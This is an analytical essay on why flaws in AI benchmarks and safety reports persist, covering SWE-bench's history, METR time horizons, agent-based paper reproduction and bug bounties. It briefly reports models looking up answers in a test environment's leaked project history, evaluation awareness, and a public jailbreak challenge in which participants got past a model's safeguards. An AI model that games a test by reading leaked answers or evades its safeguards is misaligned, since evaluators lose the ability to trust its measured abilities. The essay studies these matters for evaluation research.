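Witkin was right that individual horizons are unreliable. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. He was also right that the margins of error should be wider, though by much less than he expected. But when a reader argued in the comments on Transformer that the graph must contain some information, Witkin answered that "the proper update is zero". He accepted that AI is getting better at software engineering, but thought the graph could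 not show how fast. The later analyses make that view hard to defend, at least for software tasks like METR's.

They do not prove that the growth rate is exact. METR's change of tasks shortened the recent doubling time by about 20%, twice the largest change ErnestScribbler found, so the choice of tasks seems to matter more than the noise in the human times. The rate may also be a poor guide to other kinds of work. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

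### Which flaws this view explains

If flaws persisted mainly because they were hard to fix or still disputed, people would quickly correct any flaw that had an easy, agreed remedy. The table sorts the main flaws by how easy and how widely agreed their remedies are. The sorting is a judgement, and some flaws could go in more than one row.

| Obstacle to correction | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows a reliable remedy | Evaluation awareness; raters who disagree about what is harmful |
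| A remedy exists but is slow or expensive | Missing human times for very long tasks; benchmarks that go out of date; too few repeated runs of AI agents |
| Experts dispute the flaw or its size | The use of time horizons to forecast progress; the share of wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam; private testing on Arena |
| Little, because the remedy is known and cheap | Claims broader than a benchmark supports; missing margins of error; safety reports that do not explain their conclusions |

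The view explains well why evaluation awareness persists, since both developers and their critics would like to remove it. It is less convincing where the obstacle is expense. At the rates METR paid its recruits, timing three people for eight hours on each of the 26 long tasks that lack human completion times would cost about $31,000 to $62,000, before bonuses and failed attempts. METR could afford that, but the measure gets more expensive to repair as models improve and longer tasks are required. Timing three people at $75 an hour on a task that takes a month of working time, about 167 hours, would cost some $38,000, and 100 such tasks would cost nearly $4 million.

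Money would not solve everything. METR's author notes that a developer can train a model on any task that can be scored automatically. If METR wants to write such tasks without overestimating what models can do in real work, it would have to make them more realistic than those developers train on, which is hard for a small organisation.

Missing margins of error are a much worse fit. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is

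√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. Anyone with the score can work this out in a minute, yet most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared results without any such estimate. Lack of a method can't explain that, and nor can any serious dispute about whether chance affects scores. The same is true of a safety report that gives no reason for its conclusion. If the company has a reason, it can write it down, and if it doesn't, the problem is not the difficulty of writing.

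METR fixed its statistical mistake soon after finding it, even though the correction lowered its most striking results, so easy fixes do happen when the organization responsible for a measure wants them.

Collecting the right evidence can also narrow a dispute. In January, Witkin could only assert that uncertainty in the human times would make METR's margins of error enormous. By the end of November, an outsider, ErnestScribbler, had quantified the effect using METR's published data and code. The most important remaining doubt is whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the rest of the data.

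## Where the explanations predict different things

A flaw that lasts a year looks much the same whether its critics ran out of money, nobody gained from correcting it, a developer liked the scores, or the repair was hard. But these explanations predict that different flaws will be fixed first. If flaws persist because they serve developers' interests, those that make models look worse should be fixed sooner than those that make models look better. If they persist because critics lack money, companies should quickly make any change that takes only a paragraph, and well-funded critics should get more flaws corrected than poorly funded ones with equally good evidence. If they persist because repairs are hard, flawed practices with a ready substitute should be fixed first. If they persist because nobody gains from correcting them, even easy fixes should wait until somebody does.

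SWE-bench, a family of programming tests, is a good case for comparing these predictions because critics have documented both flaws that raise its scores and flaws that lower them. Its owners have corrected some of each.

### The history of SWE-bench

The original SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with a real bug report or feature request that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change, called a patch. The patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests from the programmers' fix.

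Programmers write such tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works. In one task, the reported problem was that the software ignored a setting. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the programmers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, which its Preparedness Framework treats as a risk, and worried that some of the tasks understated the models' ability. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI discarded any task in which even one reviewer found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of them. In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared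 with 16% of the original set.

This clean-up concentrated on tests that reject correct patches. Two months later, in *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for tests that accept bad ones. They read 251 patches with which a GPT-4 agent had passed the original benchmark. For 32.67% of them, the bug report or its comments contained the solution. Another 31.08% were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and passed because the tests were weak. Aleithan and colleagues concluded that the agent's success rate was 3.97%, not 12.47%. That slightly exaggerates the drop, because the higher figure includes 35 passes that were not confirmed in the logs, and without them it would be 10.9%. In SWE-bench Verified, they found 62 of the agent's 112 passes suspicious, including 37 with leaked solutions.

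In 2025 users discovered another leak. The test environment included the project's later history, which contained the programmers' real fix, and some newer models looked it up.

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were at fault for the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). Most of the faulty tests required details that the task description didn't mention. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

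OpenAI also found *contamination*, meaning that the models' training data had included some tasks and answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of an official fix from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, urged other developers to stop too, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI.

In July, less than five months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation and named no replacement.

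In October, a team from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI published a corrected version of the benchmark (Dan, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026). They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which together made up 66% of the original set. That share is about twice OpenAI's estimate, mainly because it includes 223 tasks in which the team changed only the grading files. Without those tasks, it is 35%. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the corrected tasks, so the benchmark, though now reliable, can no longer separate the best models.

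### Flaws that flatter and flaws that don't

This history seems at first to support the view that developers' interests decide which flaws get fixed. Within ten months of the benchmark's release, OpenAI paid to remove flaws that lowered scores. But in July 2026, 21 months after Aleithan and colleagues' paper appeared, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) still found tasks in Verified whose bug reports contained the solution, though it called this "arguably allowable".

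SWE-Bench Pro allows a closer comparison, because one owner controlled both kinds of repair. Scale AI removed some outdated tests in February 2026, according to its project page, *SWE-Bench Pro*. Some worked only in 2025, so even a correct patch would now fail. Users had reported in 2025 that the project history revealed the answers, and one reported it again in 2026. Yet in June *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that the public files could still contain the later history. Four Qwen models all scored higher when told how to use that history. Dan and colleagues removed the history in the October version, at least nine months after the first report.

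The table adds Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results using the original code.

| Flaw | Effect on scores | First public evidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tests that reject correct patches | Lowers | By August 2024 | August 2024, incomplete |
| Grading errors in CORE-Bench | Lowers | December 2025 | Within days |
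| Wrong chemistry and biology answers in HLE | Lowers | July 2025 | September 2026, in a new version |
| Solutions in SWE-bench Verified's bug reports | Raises | October 2024 | None by July 2026 |
| Later project history visible in SWE-bench | Raises | 2025 | By early 2026 |
| Later project history visible in SWE-Bench Pro | Raises | 2025 | October 2026 |
| Shortcuts in CORE-Bench | Raises | June 2026 | June 2026 |
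| HLE questions that a web search could answer | Raises | April 2025 | April 2025 |

The pattern slightly favours the developers' interests, but HLE is an exception, since its makers removed the searchable questions long before they dealt with errors that lowered every good model's score. Some of the fastest corrections in the table are fast only because the owner announced the flaw and the fix together.

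The CORE-Bench grading errors illustrate how a developer's interest can speed up a correction. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the benchmark's owners that they were underrating the company's model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model's score rose from 42% to 78% with a different agent setup, then close to the maximum after the owners corrected the grading by hand. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the public ranking, now describes the benchmark as solved. A company's employee would probably be slower to report an error that helped its model.

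Flaws that make models look better also last longer for an innocent reason, which is that people investigate failures more than successes. OpenAI's audit of Verified examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed a task that every model passed because of a weak test. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, human reviewers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while OpenAI's automated process found this in only 4.1%. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that the shortcuts in CORE-Bench were hard to spot until agents were capable enough to exploit them.

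Flaws that inflate scores can also be harder to repair. Dan and colleagues changed or removed 480 tasks and sorted them by their main fault. In 403 of them, the fault could make a correct patch fail, and the team repaired 357 of these, often by adding a missing requirement to the description. Another 56 had leaked solutions or weak tests. The team repaired only 19 of those and discarded the rest, mostly because fixing a weak test means writing a better one, which the engineers did not do. The difficulty of repairs therefore predicts some of the same pattern as developers' self-interest.

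Programming scores complicate the comparison further because developers use them both to advertise models and to judge how dangerous they are. A flaw that lowers the score is bad for advertising but makes the model look safer. When OpenAI fixed such flaws in 2024, its models looked more capable but also riskier, which it said was the purpose. If developers act out of self-interest, we would expect them to leave low scores alone on a test that measures only a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's recalculated score on AI research tasks is evidence against that prediction, but it is only one case.

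### Who gained when SWE-Bench Pro fell

A flaw that makes one company's models look better hurts its rivals, so developers don't all have the same interest in fixing it. In May 2026 the data company Datacurve launched its own programming test, DeepSWE, along with an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat reported that the audit found Claude models had passed some tasks by reading the answer in the project history.

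Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in mid-June. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the ranking's other tests. The switch raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 73 but behind Anthropic's Fable 5, which came first with 77. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro about three weeks later, around the launch of its GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* noted.

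Datacurve had a rival product to promote, and OpenAI had a model that the old test made look bad. Like the short sellers in Ljungqvist and Qian's study, both stood to gain from exposing a flaw. Dan and colleagues' later repairs suggest that the criticism was sound. But unpaid users had pointed out the leak months earlier without persuading anyone to abandon the benchmark. This fits the view that flaws go uncorrected until someone stands to gain from correcting them. It also shows that competition between developers can get a flaw fixed.

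### Fixes that needed little work

In 2025, Stein-Perlman asked companies to state which results would change their minds. His request is a good test of the view that flaws persist because of the burden on critics, since making it placed little burden on him and a company could meet it in a few paragraphs. Anthropic partly did so within fifteen months, but there is little sign that the practice became common soon after he asked.

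Stating in advance what result would count as unsafe can take only a paragraph, but a company that does so may later have to delay a profitable model. The slow response is therefore more consistent with developers protecting their interests than with repairs being difficult. A company might also decline to state a threshold because it doesn't know where it should be.

Academic papers help test these explanations, because researchers lose nothing by stating which version of a test they used. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that the original SWE-bench paper did not report the benchmark's release number, the version of the grading software, an explicit rule for partial credit or the cost of running the models. Neither commercial self-interest nor difficulty easily explains these omissions. But the SWE-bench paper appeared before anyone had proposed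 this particular checklist, so its omissions show what researchers neglect by habit, not what they would refuse to report if asked.

The leak in SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence, because critics had proved the flaw and produced a working repair. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes how it hid the project history in its own copy, replaced it with a new history containing a single entry, and blocked the main GitHub addresses. CAIS shared the repaired copy and warned that the official files in Harbor, a widely used testing tool, might still be vulnerable. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI describes a similar precaution with the older benchmark, deleting everything in the history after the original bug report. People who needed reliable scores could fix their own copies without fixing the version everyone else used.

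The owner of a benchmark has to do more than write the patch. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor proposed that benchmarks should release frequent small fixes, as software projects do. A professional benchmark maintainer objected in the comments that rerunning old models takes a lot of work, and may be impossible because companies have withdrawn them.

Even so, the larger repair was not very expensive. Dan and colleagues used 404 hours of work by 23 contracted engineers, about two hours for each of the 200 tasks their final audits flagged. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its engineers, that would cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000, about as much as one run of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. This estimate for the repair excludes computing and the companies' own staff.

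Making flaws easier to find doesn't seem to make benchmark owners commit to maintenance. Stanford's *Researchers work to squash 'fantastic bugs' hidden in AI benchmarks* describes a method that combines statistics with a language model to find suspicious questions. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged for review had real flaws. The researchers offered to work with the owners and got a "mixed" reaction. Most owners agreed that benchmarks should be more reliable, but they were often reluctant to promise continuous improvement. This directly supports the view that upkeep goes unrewarded, although the account of the owners' reaction comes from the researchers who criticized the benchmarks.

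### Richer critics and ready substitutes

Some well-funded critics got faster results, but they also had advantages besides funding. Aleithan and colleagues, a university team, published their evidence of leaked solutions in October 2024, and Verified remained the standard benchmark for another sixteen months. When OpenAI criticised Verified, it also stopped using the benchmark itself, so the criticism came with an immediate change at one large developer at least. Scale AI released its corrected benchmark three months after OpenAI's audit, but its team may have started work before the audit came out.

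METR and Stein-Perlman are a closer comparison because both reviewed companies' safety reports. Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response to METR within weeks, while Stein-Perlman waited more than a year for a partial response. But METR had Anthropic's cooperation, and the two critics asked for different things. Access and reputation may matter more than money in these cases.

Cases involving government institutes help little with this comparison. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after Britain's AI Security Institute broke through them, but no critic with fewer resources is known to have presented the same evidence, so we cannot tell whether the institute's resources influenced OpenAI's decision.

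Spending money can also leave a flaw unfixed. OpenAI paid for three reviews of each task in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but its own audit later found that at least 82 of the 500 tasks it had kept, or about 16%, were bad. Between the reviews and the audit, Epoch AI had confidently estimated that 5 to 10% were flawed. Both organisations had expertise, which supports the view that good programming tests are hard to make.

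The evidence about substitutes is mixed. Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE within about three weeks of its launch, and OpenAI had SWE-Bench Pro available when it gave up Verified. But OpenAI then abandoned SWE-Bench Pro without choosing a replacement. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues offered 548 newer tasks without leaked solutions, and most of the field ignored the tasks. They were a weak substitute, since about two-thirds of the patches that passed their tests still didn't solve the problem. HLE-Verified has not displaced the original HLE either.

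Old benchmarks also stay in use after a major user stops using them. In mid-2026 the SWE-bench website still described SWE-bench Verified as suitable for "reliable evaluation", and Epoch AI lists results for it under the label "Flawed". A warning label takes almost no effort to add and lets readers keep comparing new models with older ones, but it only works if readers notice it.

### How the predictions did

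The ratings in this table are judgements based on a handful of cases.

| Prediction | Evidence | View it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that lower scores go first | SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro fit, HLE does not | Developers' interests, though flattering flaws are also harder to find and repair | Weak |
| Cheap changes follow soon after a request | Companies were slow to state thresholds, and the SWE-Bench Pro leak lasted at least nine months | Developers' interests or lack of reward, over critics' costs | Moderate |
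| Richer critics get more corrected | OpenAI and METR got quicker results, but had more control or access | Critics' costs, if money was what mattered | Weak |
| Flaws with a ready substitute go first | Artificial Analysis switched quickly, but few people adopted SWE-Bench+ | Difficulty of repair, slightly | Weak |
| Easy fixes wait until somebody gains | Rivals helped bring down SWE-Bench Pro, and owners resist promising upkeep | Lack of reward | Moderate |

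The explanations are compatible, because each can apply at a different stage of correcting a flaw. The burden on critics matters most when someone has to prove the flaw. Disagreement can delay acceptance that the flaw exists, as when the Arena's organisers and critics argued over what counts as a fair advantage. The lack of reward and the developers' interests matter most at the last stage, when the owner has to make the change.

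One benchmark can have flaws stuck at different stages. Users had already proved the leak in SWE-Bench Pro, so more money for critics would not have fixed it much sooner. It needed only an owner willing to remove it. Better rewards for the owner would not by themselves solve contamination. Dan and colleagues can stop a model from looking up an answer during the test, but they acknowledge that they can't stop it from remembering one it saw in training.

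### A study that could separate the explanations

Better evidence would require a list of flaws chosen without regard to which became famous. Researchers could choose 50 benchmarks and a set of company safety reports, then spend two years recording every specific complaint about them as it arrives. This would capture the flaws that owners quietly fix and the ones that critics give up on.

The register would need to record when each flaw was reported, proved, accepted by the owner and corrected. It would also need to record the cost of proving and fixing the flaw, the critic's budget and access, whether a good substitute existed, and who would gain from a correction. People who don't know the outcome should estimate the costs and judge whether the flaw raises or lowers scores, because once a fix is known to have taken two years, it is easy to say that it was difficult.

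The researchers could then compare how quickly owners correct different kinds of flaw, while counting the flaws that remain open. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in speed, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They would need roughly

number of corrections = 7.85 / (*p* × (1 − *p*) × (ln *r*)²)

where *p* is the share of flaws that flatter models and *r* is how many times faster owners correct the others. If owners correct unflattering flaws twice as fast and half the flaws are flattering, the study needs about 65 corrections. If only 12% are flattering, as in Dan and colleagues' count, it needs about 155. That is a realistic number for programming benchmarks, many of which have public pages where users report problems. Comparing flaws within the same benchmark would help separate the flaw's effect on scores from the owner's general diligence.

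A register would still leave some doubt, because well-funded critics may choose different flaws from those that poorly funded critics choose. A funder could reduce that doubt with a randomized experiment, much as the American short-selling pilot did in finance. The funder could start with a list of suspected flaws and pay critics to prove a random selection of them. It could then randomly assign the owners of the proven flaws to receive a finished repair, an offer of money for upkeep, or only the evidence.

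If paying critics to prove flaws led to many more corrections, the expense of proving them would be the likely obstacle. If giving owners finished repairs had a large effect, that would suggest that flaws persist because they are hard to fix. A large effect from paying for upkeep would suggest that owners have too little reward for doing it. If owners who build models themselves accepted this help for flaws that make their models look worse, but not for equally simple flaws that make their models look better, self-interest would be the best explanation.

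The experiment would work less well for safety reports. Only a dozen or so companies have published safety frameworks, and they watch one another, so a change at one could spread to the rest. Researchers would instead have to use the register to compare requests made to the same company, such as a request to explain a reassuring result and a request, equally easy to meet, to explain an alarming one.

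## Making flaws cheaper to find and prove

A critic of an AI test has to pay for computing and staff time, may break a company's terms of service, and can go a year without a result to show a funder. Different measures address each of these problems. Checking now takes much less labour because AI agents can read a paper, run its code and compare the output with the published results. Legal protection, rewards and long-term grants have a longer history in other fields, but there is less evidence of their effects in AI.

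### Agents that repeat published experiments

In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised a mass check of papers from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) sets out the rules. Between 15 July and 2 August, entrants picked papers, had coding agents test the claims one by one, and published a logbook of each attempt, including failures and simplifications.

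Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, which contained 35,908 claims. At least one claim held up in 51% of the papers, and 266 reproduced fully. Another team or the original test contradicted at least one claim in about 510 papers (23%). Entrants chose what to test and often ran much smaller experiments than the originals, so the 23% is not an estimate of how many ICML papers are wrong.

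Some of the problems entrants found were real and serious. They included a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code trained a model towards a different goal from the one described in the text. In another paper, padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long, had distorted the evaluation.

#### The automated judge

A language model judged the logbooks by deciding whether the evidence in each one supported its conclusion about each claim. This is easier than deciding whether the claim is true. The organisers checked the prize winners themselves.

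The difference shows in an anonymous comment under a post by ProCreations, the entrant in second place. The commenter rebuilt the ranking from the project's public files and found 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. They came from 240 papers, close to the 242 on which Abid reports conflicting results. If all of those papers are among the 23%, independent teams disagreed about nearly half of the papers with a failed claim.

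One disputed claim was a mathematical statement about a range of values, including its upper end. ProCreations tested the upper end and found that the statement failed there. Another entrant tested four values inside the range, saw a miss near the edge and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks, although ProCreations ran the better experiment.

Entrants earned two points for a conclusive result, whether it confirmed or refuted the claim. Researchers who get credit only for debunking are tempted to invent flaws, and this scoring removed that temptation. But it also rewarded quantity, and the winner submitted 363 logbooks in 19 days.

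Some entries had very little substance. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, examined a benchmark for recommending AI agents by giving a small model five unrelated mathematics problems. Others needed little computation and were potentially useful. *Falsification logbook* recalculated six claims from a paper's own tables in a few seconds, without running any model. It reported that a fall in accuracy given as 45% was really 26 percentage points, or 35% in relative terms, which anyone with the paper can check.

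#### Nine dollars or nine thousand

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 entrants and another $4,500 in credits as prizes. That totals $19,500, or only about $9 a paper, although entrants also had to pay for their own coding agents.

Repeating a paper's experiments at full scale costs about a thousand times as much. SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, audited all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks, the top 0.7% of submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that fully reproducing one of these papers costs a median of about $8,900, and more than $100,000 for 17 of them. Agents have made reading and programming cheap, but a critic who needs to retrain a large model or repeat an expensive agent test still needs a large budget.

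SAI's agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers. 机器之心 counts those eight out of 105 completed reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts them out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Either way, fewer than one paper in eleven passed the 80% mark. One paper's main selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31%. Four other papers depended on models that companies had since withdrawn, so no one can repeat those experiments, though that isn't a mistake in the science.

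#### When a failed run is not a flaw

A smaller project shows that a count of failed runs can be misleading. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent check 133 figures and tables in 36 papers for the STAI-X conference. Each paper's authors first stated which command produced each result, how long it took and what they could not share. The agent had 30 minutes per result. A second agent then decided whether the authors needed to do anything, and people approved every request before it went to the authors.

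The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the 133 results. In 68 of those cases (80%), it found nothing for the authors to fix, and the usual reason for the failure was that the experiment was too long for the time limit. If the conference had reported every failed run as a flaw, most of those complaints would have been pointless. Three of the 48 successful runs did need attention, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

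The authors' answers affected the verdicts. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit on ten papers with blank forms, the agent called for action on 72% of results, compared with 58% when it had the authors' answers. Most of the difference is probably false alarms that the authors could explain. But in one paper the authors had told the agent to build a table from saved results, and it did so three times without looking further. An agent with a blank form traced the numbers back to the original data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. A critic who relies on a developer's guidance saves time but may miss the developer's mistakes.

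#### How many authors corrected anything

At STAI-X, ten teams received a total of 20 complaints. All ten updated their code, and two also revised their papers. The teams had a strong reason to respond because the conference would not publish a paper with an unresolved complaint. But a complaint could be resolved without the experiment being reproduced. In six cases, the agent recommended closing the complaint after confirming that the authors had supplied the missing code, although it could not run the whole experiment.

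The ICML project had no such power over authors. Abid reports that authors the organisers contacted had confirmed several findings and begun corrections, but there seems to be no public count of corrected papers. The organisers also had to correct their own errors. In one case that Dong and colleagues describe, the organisers withdrew an accusation after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

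Both projects worked with conference papers, many of which come with code. An agent can't repeat a developer's safety test on an unreleased model, or a red-teaming exercise whose prompts the company keeps secret. For those tests, cheaper labour helps mainly the developer's own staff and the few evaluators it gives access.

### Reading for mistakes

A language model can also look for errors cheaply, without running anything. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective errors, such as wrong formulas or numbers that differed between the text and a table, and a second tried to filter out false alarms. This cost less than $0.50 a paper.

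The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 in each. Most were minor, but some were fatal. In one paper, a single invalid step in a probability argument undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

To see how far they could trust the flags, Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of them by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60%. If those two rates applied to all the papers, the true number of mistakes would be higher than the number of flags:

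4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6 = 6.5 per paper

This is only a rough guide, because the checker had already flagged something serious in every hand-checked paper, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

The checker also suggested repairs, correctly fixing 157 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, or 65%. The 75.8% success rate in the paper's abstract is the share of suggested repairs that were correct, so it excludes mistakes for which the checker had no suggestion.

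Confirming what the model finds costs far more than running it. The model produced roughly 11,650 flags across the 2,500 papers for less than $1,250. If an expert earning $75 an hour needed 20 minutes to examine each flag, checking them all would cost about $290,000.

Later systems are also designed to make flaws easier to confirm. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, describes an agent they built that compares a paper with its code, identifies the exact lines where they differ, and in about half of cases writes a short program that demonstrates the problem. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Eleven researchers examined 120 of them and judged only two to be incorrect, although they considered another ten trivial.

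An agent that raises few false alarms can still miss flaws. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a set of lecture slides, reports that the best system found 46.7% of a separate set of 92 real discrepancies between papers and code. A clean report from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is sound.

Checking a paper with several AI review tools can catch more errors than using any one of them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review services. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. Combining the tools' results would also increase the number of false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

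The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. The same tools may miss many of the flaws in safety reports, because those are often omissions too, such as the missing reasoning that Stein-Perlman complained about. A model might do better with a list of what a report should contain, such as thresholds, margins of error and the number of attempts allowed. None of these studies tested this on a developer's safety report.

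### Permission to test and somewhere to report

Cheap agents don't help a researcher who is afraid of breaking the law. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes, based mainly on practice in software security, where companies have dealt with uninvited testers for decades.

They first want a standard form for reporting flaws, and *rules of engagement* so that researchers know in advance what testing is acceptable. The form is meant to help the developer reproduce a flaw and rank it against others. Without it, a company that receives the email "your model gives dangerous advice" has to ask which version and prompt produced the advice, and how often it happens.

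The second proposal is that developers accept reports on a broad range of flaws and offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The third is shared infrastructure for sending reports to everyone affected by a flaw, since a method that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

The safe harbour reduces the expected cost of legal disputes, which never appears in a research budget. Suppose a researcher sees a 1% chance that a project will lead to a legal dispute costing $200,000. The expected cost is $2,000, about what one team spent on an entire mathematics benchmark. A university may be able to absorb a $200,000 loss, but a student probably can't and may reasonably drop the project.

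Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, agree that companies' terms of service can discourage researchers from looking for important flaws. Both co-wrote Longpre and colleagues' paper, and their company's business is running bug bounties, so it would benefit if developers took their advice. The legal risk could still be real, but nobody seems to have measured how many studies it prevents.

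In January 2026 HackerOne published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, not to sue over it, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. It also agrees to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim. The safe-harbour terms cover only the systems of companies that adopt them.

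Developers have been quicker to accept the parts of these proposals that resemble ordinary software security. OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty gave legal protection to people who looked for security flaws in its software, but excluded jailbreaks and other problems with its models' outputs. Anthropic later worked with HackerOne on a bounty that covered its models' safeguards. Such programmes give researchers somewhere to report particular kinds of flaw, and some protection when they do. Most still do not cover concerns that a dangerous-capability test has too few attempts or that a system card draws the wrong conclusion. Reporting a flaw to every affected developer through a single channel does not seem to have become standard either.

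A safe harbour also doesn't extend outsiders' access, so they can test only what they can already reach, which is usually the released product. Someone with complete legal immunity but an ordinary account would not have found the vulnerabilities that METR's researchers found inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Paying for what critics find

Making flaws cheaper to find and prove does little if the critic keeps only a tiny share of the benefit, as in the earlier example of a $10 million repair. Several schemes increase that share, differing in who pays and, above all, in what the critic must show before being paid.

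| Scheme | What triggers payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's software bug bounty | A security hole in its systems | $200 to $20,000 in 2023, with a later maximum of $100,000 |
| Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, 2025 | Getting past the safeguards | $55,000 shared by four winners |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whistleblower award | Information that leads to penalties above $1 million | 10 to 30% of the money collected |
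| Paid investigation of Alzheimer's research, 2021 | Doing the work | $18,000 |

Anthropic's challenge shows how much work a prize can attract. In February 2025 the company invited the public to get past a new safeguard and make a model answer eight forbidden questions. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, reported that participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge in five days. Four of them got the model to answer all eight questions, one by using a universal jailbreak. The prizes come to about $15 per hour of work, far less than the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its engineers.

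That is cheap for the company, but most participants were paid nothing. A prize that depends on success doesn't help a critic who can't afford to begin, and it favours people who already have free time and equipment. It also requires a result that the payer can recognise without an argument. It is easy to show that a jailbreak works, but a claim that a test lacks construct validity may take months to settle, and the company would be deciding whether its own judgement was wrong.

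Bug bounties work better for benchmark questions, because an answer can be plainly wrong. The bounty for Humanity's Last Exam got major errors removed, but it missed many of the wrong chemistry and biology answers that FutureHouse found later. Participants find only the errors they know how to look for, and few of those in this bounty may have known enough chemistry.

#### Awards for insiders

An employee who reports a flaw already has access but has a great deal to lose. To offset that risk, the SEC's whistleblower programme would pay the employee between $4 million and $12 million on a $40 million penalty, enough to compensate for a lost career. Dyck and colleagues' research on fraud suggests that such sums affect whether employees report it.

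This method works only when someone has broken a law and there is a penalty to share. A developer that overstates what a benchmark shows usually hasn't broken a law, unless it has also misled its investors. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of large developers from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks, but it offers them no award. An engineer who only thinks a test is badly designed might not be protected.

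#### Short sellers and Alzheimer's research

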